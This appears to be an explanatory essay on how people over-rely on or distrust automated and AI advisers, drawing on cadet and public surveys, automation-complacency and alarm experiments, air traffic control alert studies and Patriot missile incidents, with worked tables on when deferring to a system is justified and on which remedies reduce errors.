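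The survey also differed greatly from work in a ship's combat information centre. Participants had a time limit, but they were in no danger, had no colleague to ask, and could not kill anyone with a wrong answer. The adviser always gave an opinion when it was available, so the experiment could not test whether people notice when a system reports nothing, as happened with the Patriot battery at Dhahran. The participants were cadets, not yet officers, and fewer than half of those invited took part.

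### A little knowledge of AI

In the full survey of 9,000 adults, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after AI advice. The estimated rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

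The curve is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it looks, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Few people were near the top of the scale, and the model explained very little of the variation in who switched. The curve shows that willingness to take an algorithm's advice varies somewhat with background, but it doesn't show who relied on that advice too much.

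They also found that, among people who had done badly in practice, those with little background in AI changed their answers in the right direction only about half the time, as they would have by guessing. Those with the most background did so nearly 70% of the time. This is a correlation in a small part of the sample, but it suggests that some people were better at recognising good advice, not just more or less trusting.

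People's confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. This is reasonable, since a person who can do the task has less to gain from an adviser of unknown quality.

### Why people stop watching

Long before these surveys, psychologists wanted to know why pilots miss failures in equipment they are supposed to monitor. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes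 for others.

After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing when it failed. The effect disappeared when monitoring was their only task, so they were evidently able to spot the failures but had stopped looking for them when they had two other jobs to do.

Researchers often summarise such work by saying that people are less critical of highly accurate systems. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more errors from over-reliance when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The constant system was also more accurate on average, so this comparison does not separate the effect of steadiness from that of accuracy. In the 1993 experiment, the constant group included people whose routine was steadily poor, so steadiness may matter as much as accuracy.

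### Whether uncritical acceptance is irrational

Accepting an accurate system's advice without question is often the best policy. Suppose an operator's own judgement is right 90% of the time, the system's mistakes are independent of the operator's, and friends and enemies are equally common and equally easy to recognise. An operator who ignored the system would make 100 errors in 1,000 cases.

| How often the system is right | Errors in 1,000 cases if the operator always follows it | Chance that the system is right when the operator disagrees |
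|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 31% |
| 90% | 100 | 50% |
| 95% | 50 | 68% |
| 99% | 10 | 92% |

An operator who always defers to the 99%-accurate system follows all ten of its wrong recommendations. An experiment that counted only those cases would record complete over-reliance. Overruling the system at every disagreement would correct nine of the ten errors but introduce 99 new ones.

Even if the system is probably right, an attack may not be justified. If killing a friend is 19 times as bad as missing an enemy, an operator should fire only when the chance that the target is hostile is at least 95%. An operator who thinks an aircraft is friendly when the 99%-accurate system calls it hostile should hold fire, because the chance that the aircraft is hostile is only 92%.

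Deferring becomes more dangerous if the system's accuracy can change. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a fault has reduced the system's accuracy from 99% to 70%. The first time the operator disagrees with it, the system is still about 82% likely to be right. But the operator disagrees with a faulty system about three times as often as with a sound one (34% of cases against 11%). After three disagreements in a row, the chance of a fault is about 62%, and the system's latest recommendation is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

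Only an operator who is still forming a separate judgement will notice those disagreements. The people in the 1993 experiment who stopped checking may have been dividing their attention sensibly while the automation worked, but they had also given up their means of learning that it had stopped working. Trusting a system without question, as Patriot crews had learned to do before 2003, has the same drawback. Checking a random sample of recommendations would still give operators some information about whether the system is working, with much less effort than checking them all.

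### How false alarms weaken trust in silence

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance with an alarm from reliance on its silence. Judging whether each is justified requires different evidence. If a smoke detector goes off whenever somebody makes toast but has never missed a fire, its owner has good reason to doubt the alarm but no reason to worry when it is quiet.

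People do not separate the two so neatly. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while reporting when a hard-to-read gauge left its safe range. Some had no alarm to help them, some had an alarm that was never wrong, and the rest had an alarm that was right in only 60% of the 80 trials. One version of the poor alarm caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, while the other raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The researchers told students which kind of error to expect.

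Students whose alarm often sounded falsely agreed with 93% of its true alarms but only 35% of its false ones, so they were clearly checking the gauge. They seem to have kept checking it even when the alarm was silent, because they steered worse during those periods than students with the perfect alarm. These checks were unnecessary, since their alarm never missed a failure. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no alarm.

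Misses had a narrower effect. Students whose alarm missed most failures caught nearly all the failures it missed themselves, and they always believed the alarm when it sounded.

The alarms in that experiment made only one kind of error, which is unusual outside a laboratory. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) used warnings that could both raise false alarms and miss targets in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*. Sixty students looked at blurred grids of numbers for two seconds each and said whether a 3 was present. In 200 of the 280 trials, they first saw a cue, which was red if the computer had found a 3 and green if it had not.

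Green cues were right 90% of the time in both groups. Students also gave them weight when the red cues were right 95% of the time, but gave them none when the red cues were right only 75% of the time. Making the green cues less accurate had no measurable effect on how students treated the red ones. The researchers suggest that people may fear missing something more than raising a false alarm, so any loss of trust makes them start checking for themselves.

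The students also relied too little on good advice. The more accurate cues alone would have been right about 92% of the time, but students who had both the cue and the picture did worse, with scores equivalent to roughly 85% at first and 88% later. They were told after every trial whether they had been right, so they had a fair chance to learn how good the cues were.

In an earlier experiment with a simulated production plant, however, Meyer (2001) found in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* that students partly adjusted to how informative a warning was but kept responding to useless ones throughout.

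A missile crew that has seen many false tracks may come to distrust the system's silence as well as its alarms. It may then watch the raw radar picture more closely when the display is empty and notice a threat that the computer has missed. But this takes attention that the crew needs for other tasks.

### The disputed "cry wolf" effect

Air traffic controllers have an alarm that sounds when two aircraft appear to be on course to pass too close to each other. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar records around 495 of these alerts and classified 45% as false, with rates at different centres ranging from 28% to 58%. If people learn from false alarms to ignore true ones, controllers at the centres with the highest rates should have missed more true alerts or reacted more slowly.

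They did neither. Controllers at those centres left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that these were true alerts. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alarm sounded. The sample contained only about 270 true alerts, so the study could have missed a small effect, but a large one is unlikely.

Researchers at the US aviation authority were more worried. In *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, and warned that so many useless ones might desensitise them. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at centres handling high-altitude traffic were a nuisance, along with 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low.

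These findings can be reconciled. A nuisance alert can be correct but useless because the controller has already dealt with the problem, so the nuisance rate should be higher than the false alarm rate. Allendoerfer and colleagues also found that when controllers acted, they had most often done so before the alert. A lack of response is therefore poor evidence that controllers had begun ignoring alerts. Wickens and colleagues tested that possibility more directly by looking at true alerts separately.

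False alarms can do harm even if nobody ignores a true one. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) report that experts judged 99.9% of the alerts they reviewed to be false, partly because the system combined position data from different sensors badly. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 19 said false alerts increased their workload and 10 said false alerts worsened their grasp of the traffic.

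The reassuring result probably does not apply to many weapon crews. Controllers watch the aircraft themselves and can see a conflict developing, so the alarm is a backup. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 depended on the computer's classification and had about a minute to judge it. A crew in that position that learns to discount alarms has little else to rely on.

People can reasonably respond less readily to an alarm that is often false, but they make a mistake if they stop looking for other evidence or keep discounting the alarm after engineers have repaired the fault.

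### Seeing an error, and hearing the reason for it

A visible mistake can damage trust more than it should. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies in which students looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army post in Oklahoma, and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid gave its own answer. The students at first assumed the aid was reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even aids that deserved their trust.

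Telling students why the automated aid might err restored their trust in it and made them rely on it more, even when it did not deserve that trust. The explanation seems to have reassured them, because an error with a known cause is less alarming than an unexplained one, whether or not the cause is still there.

An explanation would be more useful if it helped people predict which recommendations were wrong. A missile crew that knows the computer can misclassify an aircraft descending to land as an anti-radiation missile has something to check on a particular track, and a reason to keep trusting the computer about the rest. Knowing only that the computer sometimes makes mistakes with aircraft would help the crew very little.

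### Remedies that improve the choice

A remedy for over-reliance can easily make decisions worse. Suppose, as an invented example, that an adviser is right in 80 cases out of 100, and that people who reject its correct advice end up with the wrong answer.

| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 72 | 12 | 20 |
| A general warning that makes people a third less likely to accept any advice | 48 | 8 | 40 |
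| A check that exposes half of the wrong advice they would have accepted | 72 | 6 | 14 |

The general warning reduces the number of times people follow wrong advice, but it doubles the total number of errors. It would look successful in a study that measured only the first effect, so a remedy has to be judged on both right and wrong advice.

Telling people how thoroughly an adviser has been tested mostly raises or lowers their trust in it. In the survey of 9,000 adults, describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised the rate of changed answers by about 1.7 percentage points. The description made little difference to people who distrusted AI in general. It could not improve anyone's accuracy because the researchers had made it unrelated to whether the advice was right. A confidence figure for each recommendation might improve accuracy if low figures marked the doubtful cases, but these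 experiments did not test one.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with an algorithm's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. This fits the result from Fort Sill, where the explanation changed how much students trusted the aid but did not make their trust more accurate.

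Asking people to decide before they see the advice is a plausible remedy for over-reliance, since it gives them a judgement to compare with the system's. Everyone in the West Point experiment and the nine-country survey did this, and the screen reminded them of their first answer. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so we cannot tell whether deciding first helped. It did not fully protect the public group, who still followed wrong advice about 18% of the time. Seeing the advice first does not always lead to over-reliance either, since the students who saw a red or green cue before each grid gave it too little weight.

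Training looks promising but is unproven. The cadets followed wrong advice less often, apparently without rejecting right advice more often, which is what good training should achieve. But people aren't randomly assigned to attend West Point, so something other than training could explain the result. A stronger test would be to train a randomly chosen half of a class of cadets, then compare how the two halves respond to right and wrong advice.

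Planted faults are a more specific kind of training. The closest evidence is the 1993 flight simulator experiment, in which people whose automation alternated between high and low reliability kept watching it and noticed more of its failures. A remedy also needs to keep crews from rejecting sound reports, which they might do if they expect planted faults. The students who faced 32 false alarms in 80 trials show that this can happen when there are too many. It would be safer to plant faults in exercises than in live equipment, where a crew could dismiss a real threat as another test, and to tell the crew afterwards which reports were false.

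Those same students provide the clearest example of people rejecting wrong advice while keeping the right advice. They accepted 93% of true alarms and 35% of false ones because they could read the gauge for themselves. Checking it took attention away from steering, but they had at least 18 seconds to respond to each alarm. A crew defending a ship may have little more than a minute for the whole engagement, so the independent reading has to be on a screen that somebody is already watching.
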